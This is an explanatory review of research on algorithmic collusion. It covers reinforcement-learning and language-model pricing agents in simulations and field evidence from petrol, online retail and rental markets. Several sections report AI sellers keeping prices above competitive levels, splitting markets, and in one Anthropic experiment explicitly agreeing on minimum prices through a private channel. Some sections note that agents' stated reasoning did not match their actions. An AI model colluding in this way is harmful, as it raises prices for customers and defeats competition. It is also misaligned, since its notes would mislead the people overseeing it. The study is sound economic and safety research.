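Bidders in an auction collude by keeping their bids low. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, and the winner of a second-price auction pays the highest losing bid. Motivated by online advertising, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated both types in 2022 with Q-learning bidders. Bids settled well below what the item was worth to the bidders in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

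They trace the difference to the gain from bidding only slightly more than a rival. Suppose an advertising slot is worth 1 to each of two bidders, and one of them bids 0.20. In a first-price auction, the other earns 0.75 by bidding 0.25 but only 0.05 by bidding 0.95. The best reply to a low bid is therefore another low bid, which helps the programs return to low bids together after a phase of experimentation. In a second-price auction, every winning bid earns 0.80, so a program has no reason to learn to bid low.

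First-price auctions became more competitive when the organiser told bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Google did the same when it adopted first-price auctions for advertising. Bidders need this information for counterfactual updating.

Second-price auctions are still vulnerable to some kinds of collusion. If bidders agree in advance who should win, the chosen bidder can bid the item's full value without paying more, and the others then gain nothing by breaking the agreement. But in these simulations, the second-price rule does make programs less likely to arrive at low bids through learning alone.

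### Market makers that learn their own prices

In the Kyle market the informed traders collude, but market makers can collude too. A market maker offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the spread, covers its costs and its losses to better-informed traders. Competition should narrow the spread until it just covers these, so collusion would appear as a wider spread.

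Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied Q-learning market makers with no memory of past prices, and *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* lists their result as one of the collusive outcomes that memoryless programs can reach. In another study, described in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), market makers with neural networks learned to set spreads strictly above the competitive level.

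Other work points towards competition. Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and José Penalva proved in 2022 that many learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game when two players have two options each. Their analysis of market making suggests that a large minimum price step can obstruct competition, while a smaller one lowers costs for the people who trade but makes the algorithms take longer to settle. An exchange or its regulator can change this step without knowing anything about the firms' software.

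### What real exchanges would have to be like

For the punishment result to carry over to an exchange, a few informed firms would have to meet repeatedly and be able to infer each other's trades from prices. The second condition is hard to meet, since in the simulations of Dou and colleagues, punishment prevailed only while noise orders were no larger than about 3% of an informed trader's usual order. The simulated traders also all knew the asset's exact value. Real firms have different and imperfect information, so a firm could easily mistake a rival's honest disagreement about the value for a deviation.

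Over-pruning could occur in more markets, because it doesn't require clear prices or a familiar rival. A program that has learned to trade too cautiously will do so against anyone. But it also forgoes profit, and a firm that noticed could lower the learning rate or calculate what larger orders would have earned. Dou and colleagues reply that such calculations require a correct model of the market, which firms may not have. That is a fair point for complex markets, but trading firms have a strong incentive to estimate how their orders move prices, and any one of them could start trading more aggressively on its own.

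Training time rules out learning from scratch on a live exchange. The programs of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to train, and each period ends with the asset's true value becoming known. Even if an asset expired every minute around the clock, 20 million periods would take 38 years. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first. If firms did this separately, their programs would reach the exchange without having trained against each other, and Q-learning sellers mostly failed to keep prices high under that condition. Tran and Yu add that the Kyle market leaves out order books, traders' existing holdings, multiple assets and differences in how far ahead traders plan.

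Learning programs have begun to reach real exchanges. Dou and colleagues mention that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced trading models might facilitate collusion or other market manipulation without their human managers intending or knowing it. The warning did not describe a case that the Bank had found. Evidence from real trading is still hard to get. In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum on central banking, Goldstein (2026) says researchers rely on simulated traders because data are limited.

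## Experiments with language-model sellers

Unlike a Q-learning seller, which starts with no information about markets, a language-model seller has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including text about markets. Its instructions are in ordinary words, such as a request to maximise long-run profit. In each period it reads a record of recent prices and sales, writes notes for itself and sets a price.

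The model stays the same throughout a session, and only the text it reads changes. Its notes strongly affect its pricing. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the only seller in a market, it reached the monopoly price in all 12 sessions when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased the notes after every period.

Two objections to the Q-learning results are much weaker for language models. The first is that learning takes too long. At one price change per hour, a typical Q-learning session would take 97 years, while a language-model session of 50 to 300 periods would take less than two weeks. The second is that Q-learners mostly lost their high prices when they met a new partner, but the language models never trained with a particular partner.

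Enforcement is harder to check in language models than in Q-learners. A trained Q-learner's table contains its whole pricing rule, but a language model has no such table and may choose different prices when given the same text twice.

### Two prompts for the same market

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in the market with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. The sellers saw prices and their own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. They did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and their instructions did not suggest retaliating or avoiding price wars.

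The experiment compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the seller to explore many strategies. The first added that the seller should not undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

In 21 sessions of 300 periods each, prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second prompt, a price index of 0.48. Prices were substantially higher with the first prompt and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly profit. Sellers with the first prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, so the hint about sales does not explain the gap by giving sellers new information.

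Wording had an even larger effect in first-price auctions. Bidders earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

High prices also appeared when demand varied at random and when one seller's product was better. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, a price index of about 0.71, although they describe it as about halfway between the benchmarks. The median price, 1.72, is closer to halfway. The average profit index was only 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every session, the profit index would have been well above the price index, so some sessions must have had very uneven prices or prices so high that they reduced the sellers' profits.

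Fish and colleagues call these results collusion, using a broad definition that Harrington and three co-authors proposed in 2024. It covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a person having designed it. The results meet that definition, and customers clearly paid too much. Harrington's earlier, narrower definition also requires sellers to reward high prices and punish low ones.

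### Evidence for a fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the sellers' written plans, which contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of these 221 came from sellers with the first prompt, which had led to higher prices.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They reset sessions to an early period, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't alone explain both a rise and a fall, so the sellers evidently acted on the content of the plans.

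This is good evidence that a written worry about price wars raises prices. It is weaker evidence about why prices were high in the original sessions, where about one sentence in 400 expressed that worry. It also doesn't show whether the rival would have started a price war.

Fish and colleagues looked at how each seller's price moved with its rival's. For each unit by which the rival's previous price was lower, a seller's price was 0.10 lower with the first prompt and 0.02 lower with the second. Prices were also sticky, so under the first prompt a lasting one-unit cut by the rival would eventually lower the seller's price by about 0.20. The researchers interpret this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

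The coefficients seem too small to be evidence of punishment. They are below the 0.29 to 0.44 expected of a seller that only maximises current profit, so the GPT-4 sellers reacted less than ordinary competitors would. Tran and Yu also found a coefficient of 0.21 for a model they had told to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish a rival. A regression of this kind could still miss a strong response to a rare, large price cut.

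In another experiment, Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. If fear of future retaliation kept prices up, caring less about the future should lower them. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt, and the plans mentioned price wars more often. But even a very patient seller prefers earlier profit, so this was a much smaller change than Calvano and colleagues made when they cut the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which led Q-learners to compete.

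### Forced price cuts and changes of currency

Tran and Yu tested enforcement directly with their paired-copy test, which forces one seller to undercut. They prompted nine language models to set prices, without further training, and only GPT-5.2 punished the undercutting. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 times the cut, compared with 0.37 times for a seller that maximises current profit. It stopped punishing when they told it to consider only the current period.

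GPT-5.2 rarely earned high profits. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash profit. The measured effect of the price cut on the undercutter's profit was too noisy to show a clear loss, so the conclusion that GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts is based on the size of its reaction. These sessions lasted 100 periods instead of 300, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

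Several of the other models set high prices without reacting. To test whether those prices came from an understanding of the market, Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which is like switching from dollars to dimes. This changes nothing of economic importance, so a seller that responds to profit should keep the same price index.

Suppose a seller always adds 0.50 to its cost. When the cost is 1, it charges 1.50, for a price index of 0.06, which looks like nearly perfect competition. When the cost is 10, the Nash price is 14.7 and the monopoly price is 19.2, but the seller charges only 10.50, for a price index of −0.94. An observer might conclude that the seller had started a price war, even though it followed the same rule both times.

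Tran and Yu ran this check on seven pricing agents built from six openly available models, and the index changed for six of the agents. For Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it fell from 1.86 to 0.98. In the larger currency unit, its prices would look like those of a perfect cartel. Tran and Yu call this effect anchoring because the model's prices depend on the particular numbers it is given.

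A similar check worked for trading in the Kyle market, where traders should double their orders when the standard deviation of the noise doubles. Two Qwen3-8B traders each ordered 0.80 units per unit of value when the standard deviation was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was 2. Their behavior hardly changed, but their score rose from −5.10 to 1.37 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel.

"Collusion" is the wrong word for results like these, even where the index is close to 1. The word better describes GPT-5.2's reaction to undercutting, but that reaction seldom kept prices high.

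The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. The open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but none of them retaliated.

### Four sellers from four developers

Rival firms may well use models from different developers. Lee tested this case with four sellers in the same kind of market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was its developer's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The prompt was a shortened version of the first prompt that Fish and colleagues used.

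Lee ran 20 sessions of 200 periods for each of 11 combinations and measured the last 50 periods. A session counted as settled if any seller changed its price in at most five of those periods:

| Sellers | Price index | Profit index | Settled sessions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
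| Two Gemini, two Claude | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 0.30 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

Claude markets usually settled on one price within 10 to 15 periods, and 17 of 20 had a profit index of at least 0.6. GPT markets never settled. The GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. In 14 sessions, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. Customers were worse off than under a cartel, but this was hardly collusion, since the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

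In four of the Gemini sessions, prices stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini seller charged in the first period. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. The demand formula implies that each seller earned about 0.03 per period at that price and could have earned about 0.49 by cutting its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00. The sellers would also all have gained by lowering their prices together.

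Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee argues that which models are in a market matters more than how varied they are. Gemini starts at a price of 3.00, Claude always starts at 2.50, and both largely stop adjusting after about 30 periods, so markets with Gemini tend to settle at higher prices.

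The explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the evidence for individual combinations is weak. After a correction for testing seven mixed markets, only the market with one seller of each model differed significantly from the comparable single-model markets, and only on one of Lee's two tests. The market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers had a profit index of 0.05 in the first ten sessions and 0.65 in the next ten.

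Gemini led prices up, but DeepSeek and Claude profited more. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference shifted enough customers to DeepSeek that each of its sellers had a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for each Gemini seller. Across the six markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each model, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. Fish and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when they gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts. The seller with the first prompt charged more than its rival but earned less.

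Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others charge a little less and take more of the customers. It can be part of a collusive scheme if the leader would respond to deeper cuts. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts. Later, Gemini did so after 22% and Claude after 18%. DeepSeek did so most often, after 31%, but prices in its own markets were fairly low.

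The sellers responded weakly to being undercut, so retaliation probably wasn't holding prices up. It seems more likely that prices were high because the sellers stopped adjusting them too soon. Lee calls the high prices collusion based on the profit index and did not force any price cuts. Undercuts as small as one cent counted, so the sellers might have reacted more strongly to a large one.

The sellers' vocabulary would have been misleading here too. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes and collusion in 34%, more than any other model, but its prices were not among the highest. Worry about price wars was therefore not enough to keep prices up.

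### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let two language-model firms choose how much to produce of two goods, A and B. The price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity. In the main setup, the first firm makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. The firms cannot communicate.

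If both firms maximise current profit, each produces about 47 units of the good it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per period. If each firm instead makes only the good it can make more cheaply and acts as a monopolist, it produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800.

Lin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google, pairing each with a copy of itself for 50 rounds. Many of the models divided the market. In one session with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under a complete monopoly in both goods. But only a few of the models also restricted production enough to harm buyers.

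According to Lee, pairs of different models behave much like identical pairs. *Institutional AI* (2026) reused this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and pairs from different developers colluded about as much as identical pairs.

Once a firm had left a market, it never came back. Lin and colleagues infer that the firms understood that a return would bring retaliation. Such a threat could deter even a seller with a discount factor of 0.4. A firm that made 20 units of its rival's good would earn an extra 200 in the first period, but it would lose about 356 in every later period if both firms then went back to competing permanently.

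But no firm tested the threat of retaliation by returning to a market it had abandoned, and the experimenters did not force one to. A firm that stops making a good also stops learning what the good could earn, much like a Q-learner that stops exploring too early. The cost difference gives each firm an obvious good to specialise in, though the firms also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50. The sellers split the market, and in some cases buyers paid more as a result, but that is not enough to show tacit collusion. Forcing a firm to return to the market it abandoned would show whether the other firm retaliates.

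### Sellers with a private channel

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an August post by the AI company Anthropic, includes an experiment without the ban on communication. Between three and eight agents set prices in a market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war would only destroy everyone's margins. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

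This is explicit collusion. Business simulations in which agents can e-mail each other have produced similar behavior. Anthropic does not report whether the agents kept to their minimum prices or what happened if one undercut the others.

In another version, the agents had no direct way to communicate but could see each other's prices on a public listings board. They matched prices to the penny, and Anthropic describes this as collusion too. The evidence is much weaker here, because competing sellers also end up charging the same price, close to the wholesale price, if customers see the products as identical. Matching prices therefore mean little without the price level, and Anthropic gives neither the level nor a competitive benchmark. It also doesn't report the model, the prompt, the number of sessions or any test of how the agents responded to undercutting. It is unclear whether these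 agents had talked to each other before. If they had, the board may have helped them keep an earlier agreement.

A private channel does not always lead to an enforced agreement. Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders in the Kyle market send one message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another, and none reacted when a rival deviated. The same post by Anthropic describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication in which the agents all defected at the same time.

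### Training a language model to set prices

The sellers described so far were general-purpose models with no training in setting prices. Tran and Yu also trained models for the task with reinforcement learning. They worked mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that, before training, charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13% of the Nash profit. The training method compares groups of eight sessions and makes choices more likely if they led to above-average profit, including profit in later periods.

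They trained the model against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained seller with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run for each kind. The last column shows how far a seller lowers its price per unit of a 10% cut by its rival, a figure of about 0.4 for a seller that maximises current profit:

| Rival during training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a price cut |
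|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A seller that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A seller that often undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, like the seller in the currency example, so its price index fell to −0.94 when all amounts were ten times as large. It learned nearly the same rule when only current profit counted. The two copies ended up close to the Nash price and did not respond to each other, although two copies of a model might seem especially likely to collude.

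The second rival played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model had charged in the previous period. Because this rival matched any undercut one period later, the model learned to stay at the monopoly price. When the model played against a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, but neither reacted to an undercut. A one-period price cut of 10% raised the undercutter's profit by 39% of one period's Nash profit. In all three training runs, the model learned to avoid retaliation but did not learn to retaliate.

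The third rival cut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. A costly price war would have stopped these cuts for ten periods, but the model never learned to start one. Instead, it learned to copy the rival's last price, which made it a tit-for-tat player itself. Two copies of this seller also charged 2.00 and earned almost the same profit as the previous pair. Unlike that pair, they matched a 10% cut in full, and the undercutter lost money.

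A profit index cannot distinguish these last two pairs. A regression on past prices could not either, because both pairs charged 2.00 in nearly every period.

Enforcement was weak even where it existed. If both sellers charge 2.00 and one cuts to 1.80, it earns an extra 0.09 in that period under the demand formula. If it then returns to 2.00 while its rival charges 1.80, it loses 0.10. The cut lost money in pairs whose prices then stayed low, but could be profitable in pairs that took turns charging the low price. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

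Tran and Yu found enforcement in four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and only narrowly in two of those four. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere between 14% and 79%. In two of the other five runs, copies of the trained seller undercut each other until prices collapsed. "Tacit collusion" fairly describes the four successful pairs if one accepts a test with a single price cut, though a seller could still profit from a small enough cut.

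The model failed to learn the price war mainly because it hardly ever tried one. In each training run, it tried one in 5 to 23 of its roughly 40,000 responses to an undercut. Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned to fight one against the same rival in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen those responses itself. It learned to start price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where they had forced one. Two copies of the model settled at a price of 2.00. At that price, the model matched an undercut once, and the undercutter still gained overall.

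## Observations of markets where firms use pricing algorithms

Economists who study real markets usually see only prices. They sometimes know which firms use pricing software, but rarely how it works, and they usually can't force one seller to undercut and record how its rival responds, as an experimenter can in a simulation. If prices rise after firms adopt the software, it may have learned to collude, but it may also be following a rule that a person wrote, predicting demand better than a manager could, or drawing on data that rivals share through a common vendor.

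According to Lee, there is substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice. The evidence of collusion is much weaker. None of the main field studies establishes that programs in a real market learned to collude on their own. A study of German petrol stations comes closest to showing this.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations had been reporting every price change to a government office in real time since 2013, so the software could easily track rivals' prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined whether the software raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

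No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the team inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. According to a summary by two of its members (Clark and Ershov, 2023), the team measured how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its price responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

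About 20% of stations qualified as adopters, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software. In a 2021 working paper, Assad and colleagues used three measures and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, so which stations count depends partly on the choice of measures.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins, such as having better managers. Clark and Ershov therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. Brands can subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, which makes adoption more likely regardless of a station's own circumstances. With this method, they report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The estimate would be too high if brands made other changes to their pricing policy when they introduced the software.

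Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors, which have nobody to collude with, would benefit too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, while the announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov at MSI, a marketing research institute, gives 30%. In the 2021 version of the study, the rise in two-station areas was 3.2 cents per litre, or about €1.60 for a 50-litre tank.

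Better predictions alone can't easily explain this pattern. It suggests that the software changed how stations compete, but several kinds of software could have done that.

### A year's delay and its possible causes

In the 2021 version of the paper, margins in two-station areas did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn tacit collusion. Their data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for a typical mid-2017 adopter.

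A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes in a year, whereas the simulated Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues typically needed about 850,000 periods to learn. If the stations' programs learned to collude within a year, they must have done so in far fewer periods. This is possible because, as Clark and Ershov explain, such programs first train on historical data.

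The delay also has more ordinary explanations. The vendor may have improved its software, or the programs may have needed a year of local data to estimate demand. Managers may have overruled the software at first, although vendors claim that a large majority of customers let it set prices without intervention.

The stations' reactions to each other are better evidence of collusion. Once both stations in an area had adopted pricing algorithms, each was more likely to respond immediately to its rival's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

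The method partly explains this result, because how fast a station reacts to competitors is one of the measures used to identify adopters. It does not explain why adopters reacted faster only to price cuts. But a seller that maximises only its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does, and more frequent reactions do not show that undercutting lost money. A person could also have written a rule to match price cuts. Shell introduced a price-matching policy at its German stations in 2015, before the software arrived.

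No one outside the industry knows which station used which program. Harrington (2024) writes that stations across Germany widely adopted the software of one vendor, a2i Systems. Two neighbouring stations with the same software might price alike because it draws on both stations' data. Programs that leave the rival's price out of their demand estimates could produce the same pattern, because with such programs prices rise only if both sellers' prices move together. Clark and Ershov call for a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether the effect comes from shared or separate programs.

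The petrol study is therefore good evidence that drivers paid more because of the software, but weaker evidence that stations punished undercutting. It does not prove that a program learned to punish undercutting by itself. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

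Brown and MacKay (2023) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that prices can rise even if only one seller has better software. They base this on millions of prices that they collected for allergy drugs, such as Claritin and Zyrtec, at five large online retailers. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report that each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but that some did so much more often than others. The faster ones appeared to use automated rules that react to rivals' prices.

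The market from the example on demand estimates, with sales of 12 − 2p + r, a Nash price of 4 and a monopoly price of 6, illustrates why pricing speed matters. Suppose one seller can change its price only once a week and the other every hour. The fast seller always charges 3 + p/4, the price that earns it the most against the slow seller's current price p.

If the slow seller raises its price by 1, the fast seller soon raises its own by 0.25. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers than it would if the other price stayed the same. Its sales are

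$$12-2p+\left(3+\frac{p}{4}\right)=15-1.75\,p$$

and its best price is about 4.29. The fast seller then charges 4.07. Both prices are above the Nash price, and both sellers earn more than the Nash profit of 32. The slow one earns 32.1 and the fast one 33.2.

In this example, the fast seller just maximises its current profit and the slow one takes that into account, without either punishing the other. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) describes such high prices as a separate kind of harm that arises in competitive markets, from features that pricing software at Amazon and Walmart.com already has.

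The effect is larger if the fast seller commits its software to a rule. If the rule is to match the slow seller's price, the slow seller sells 12 − p units at price p, so it charges 6, the monopoly price, and each seller earns 36. The fast seller could then earn 40.5 by charging 4.5, so the price stays at 6 only if the fast seller keeps to the rule. Matching also makes any undercut by the slow seller unprofitable, as punishment would. Brown and MacKay let firms choose rules that depend on rivals' prices and still call the resulting equilibrium competitive. It is partly a matter of definition whether a seller with such a rule is enforcing a high price or only competing with faster software.

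A difference in speed does not explain the German result, because margins there did not change when only one of two stations adopted an algorithm. It may matter more in online retail, where some shops change their prices much less often than others. According to Brown and MacKay, simple pricing algorithms can also widen price differences between sellers and lead to larger price increases from mergers.

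### Repricing rules on an online marketplace

Many merchants on Amazon sell the same product. Amazon gives the most prominent place on the product page, the Buy Box, mainly to the cheapest offer, so merchants have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Many use repricing tools that do this automatically.

Musolff reports in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that merchants lowered their prices by about 17% when they started using pricing software, and that market prices fell by almost 10%. This benefited shoppers at first. But the software vendors did not want their clients, the merchants, to end up in price wars, so they developed resetting strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that competitors will follow.

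Suppose merchant A's tool undercuts the cheapest rival by $1 until the price reaches $14 and then jumps to $26. Merchant B's tool always undercuts A by $1. When A jumps to $26, B's tool raises its price to $25, and both prices start to fall again. Merchant B never agreed to the price rise and may not have noticed it. Prices average about $20 over the cycle, although each merchant undercuts the other nearly all the time.

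In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. If prices in a market first fell by the average amount and then rose by 11.4%, they would end up less than 1% above where they began. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different groups of products, but it suggests that resetting can cancel the whole benefit of repricing tools to customers.

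Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant that used a repricing tool.

The Q-learners in Klein's simulation also learned such cycles, but on Amazon people designed the price jump and sold it as a feature. The strategy relies on competitors' software following a price upwards, so it doesn't need a threat. The marketplace evidence therefore shows that simple rules can raise prices, but not that software can learn to raise them.

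### Rental software with a common vendor

Landlords in the United States began using pricing software around 2005. RealPage now has more than 80% of the market for this software, according to slides by Calder-Wang and Kim. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, the White House (2024) estimated that landlords used a RealPage algorithm to set the rent for nearly one in four rental homes in apartment buildings.

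In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data by hand on which management companies had adopted pricing software and combined it with the rents and occupancy of individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Unlike the petrol researchers, they did not have to guess which companies had adopted the software.

The software made rents respond more to market conditions, both up and down. In downturns, adopters lowered their rents faster than other landlords. In recoveries, areas where more landlords used the software had higher rents and more empty apartments, according to an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. Both findings are consistent with software that tracks demand well, but higher rents with more vacancies are also consistent with landlords jointly holding back supply.

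To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose between buildings, then compared different assumptions about what landlords were maximising. The assumption that best fitted the data was that landlords with the same software maximised their joint profit, as a cartel would. On that assumption, coordination raised the mark-up by an average of $25 a month per home across 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year in total.

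Like a profit index, this evidence is indirect, since it infers coordination from rents and occupancy. It does not show how landlords coordinated or what happened to one that charged less. The inference also depends on comparing coordination with the right alternative. If the software pools landlords' data, each landlord learns sooner that demand is strong and may raise its rent purely in its own interest, without any collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* and develop a model to distinguish the effect of shared information from that of collusion.

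An article published by PYMNTS suggests why the estimated effect is not larger. Landlords cannot add apartments when a rival raises its rent. If twenty tenants leave a building, a neighboring building with ten vacancies can take only ten of them. Nearly full buildings therefore compete little for each other's tenants, and their owners have less to gain from coordinating.

Even if landlords did coordinate, their software may not have learned to collude. The lawsuits over rental and hotel software concern information that competitors are suspected of sharing through a third party, as does the British investigation of three hotel chains that Conventus Law describes. A common vendor can pass information between firms that never talk to each other. This is quite different from separate programs that observe only public prices.

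### Markets where people write the rules

Laboratory markets fill part of the gap between simulations and field data because they let researchers study human decisions while seeing the whole pricing rule. Werner's earlier experiments compared people with learning algorithms in the same market. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people designed the algorithms themselves, using a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools.

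The experiment involved 966 participants in fixed pairs. Each pair competed in five rounds of 50 periods. In every period, the seller with the lower price sold one unit. If prices were equal, a coin flip decided who made the sale. Sellers had no costs, could charge any whole number from 2 to 10, and took turns changing their prices. If both charged 2, the competitive price, each earned 1 per period on average. If both charged 10, each earned 5.

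Before each round, participants chose a starting price, one rule for periods after they won the sale, and another for periods after they lost it. Each rule could keep their price the same, set a fixed price, or change it relative to their own or their rival's current price. Participants could not change the rules until the round ended. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies, few enough for Hillenbrand and colleagues to calculate how each would do against every other.

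Any price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium in this market. Sellers can sustain a price of 10 if each keeps its current price after winning and matches its rival's after losing. A seller that cuts its price to 9 then earns 9 once, instead of 5 on average. The rival matches the cut, and from then on both earn an average of 4.5 instead of 5. After eight periods these losses cancel the gain, so even this mild punishment can deter a price cut.

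Hillenbrand and colleagues randomly varied the help that participants got on the dashboard:

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | Already above the competitive level |
| A neutral chatbot | No significant change |
| A warning about price wars | Higher |
| The warning and a chatbot that recommends cooperation | Higher, but no more than with the warning alone |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made strategies | Higher, but not significantly more than with the warning alone |
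| The warning and a button for tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10 | Highest |

Prices were higher mainly because participants set higher starting prices and chose less aggressive rules. Prices changed little within a round after about ten periods. The effects of the menu and the tit-for-tat button persisted into the fifth round, even as participants gained experience.

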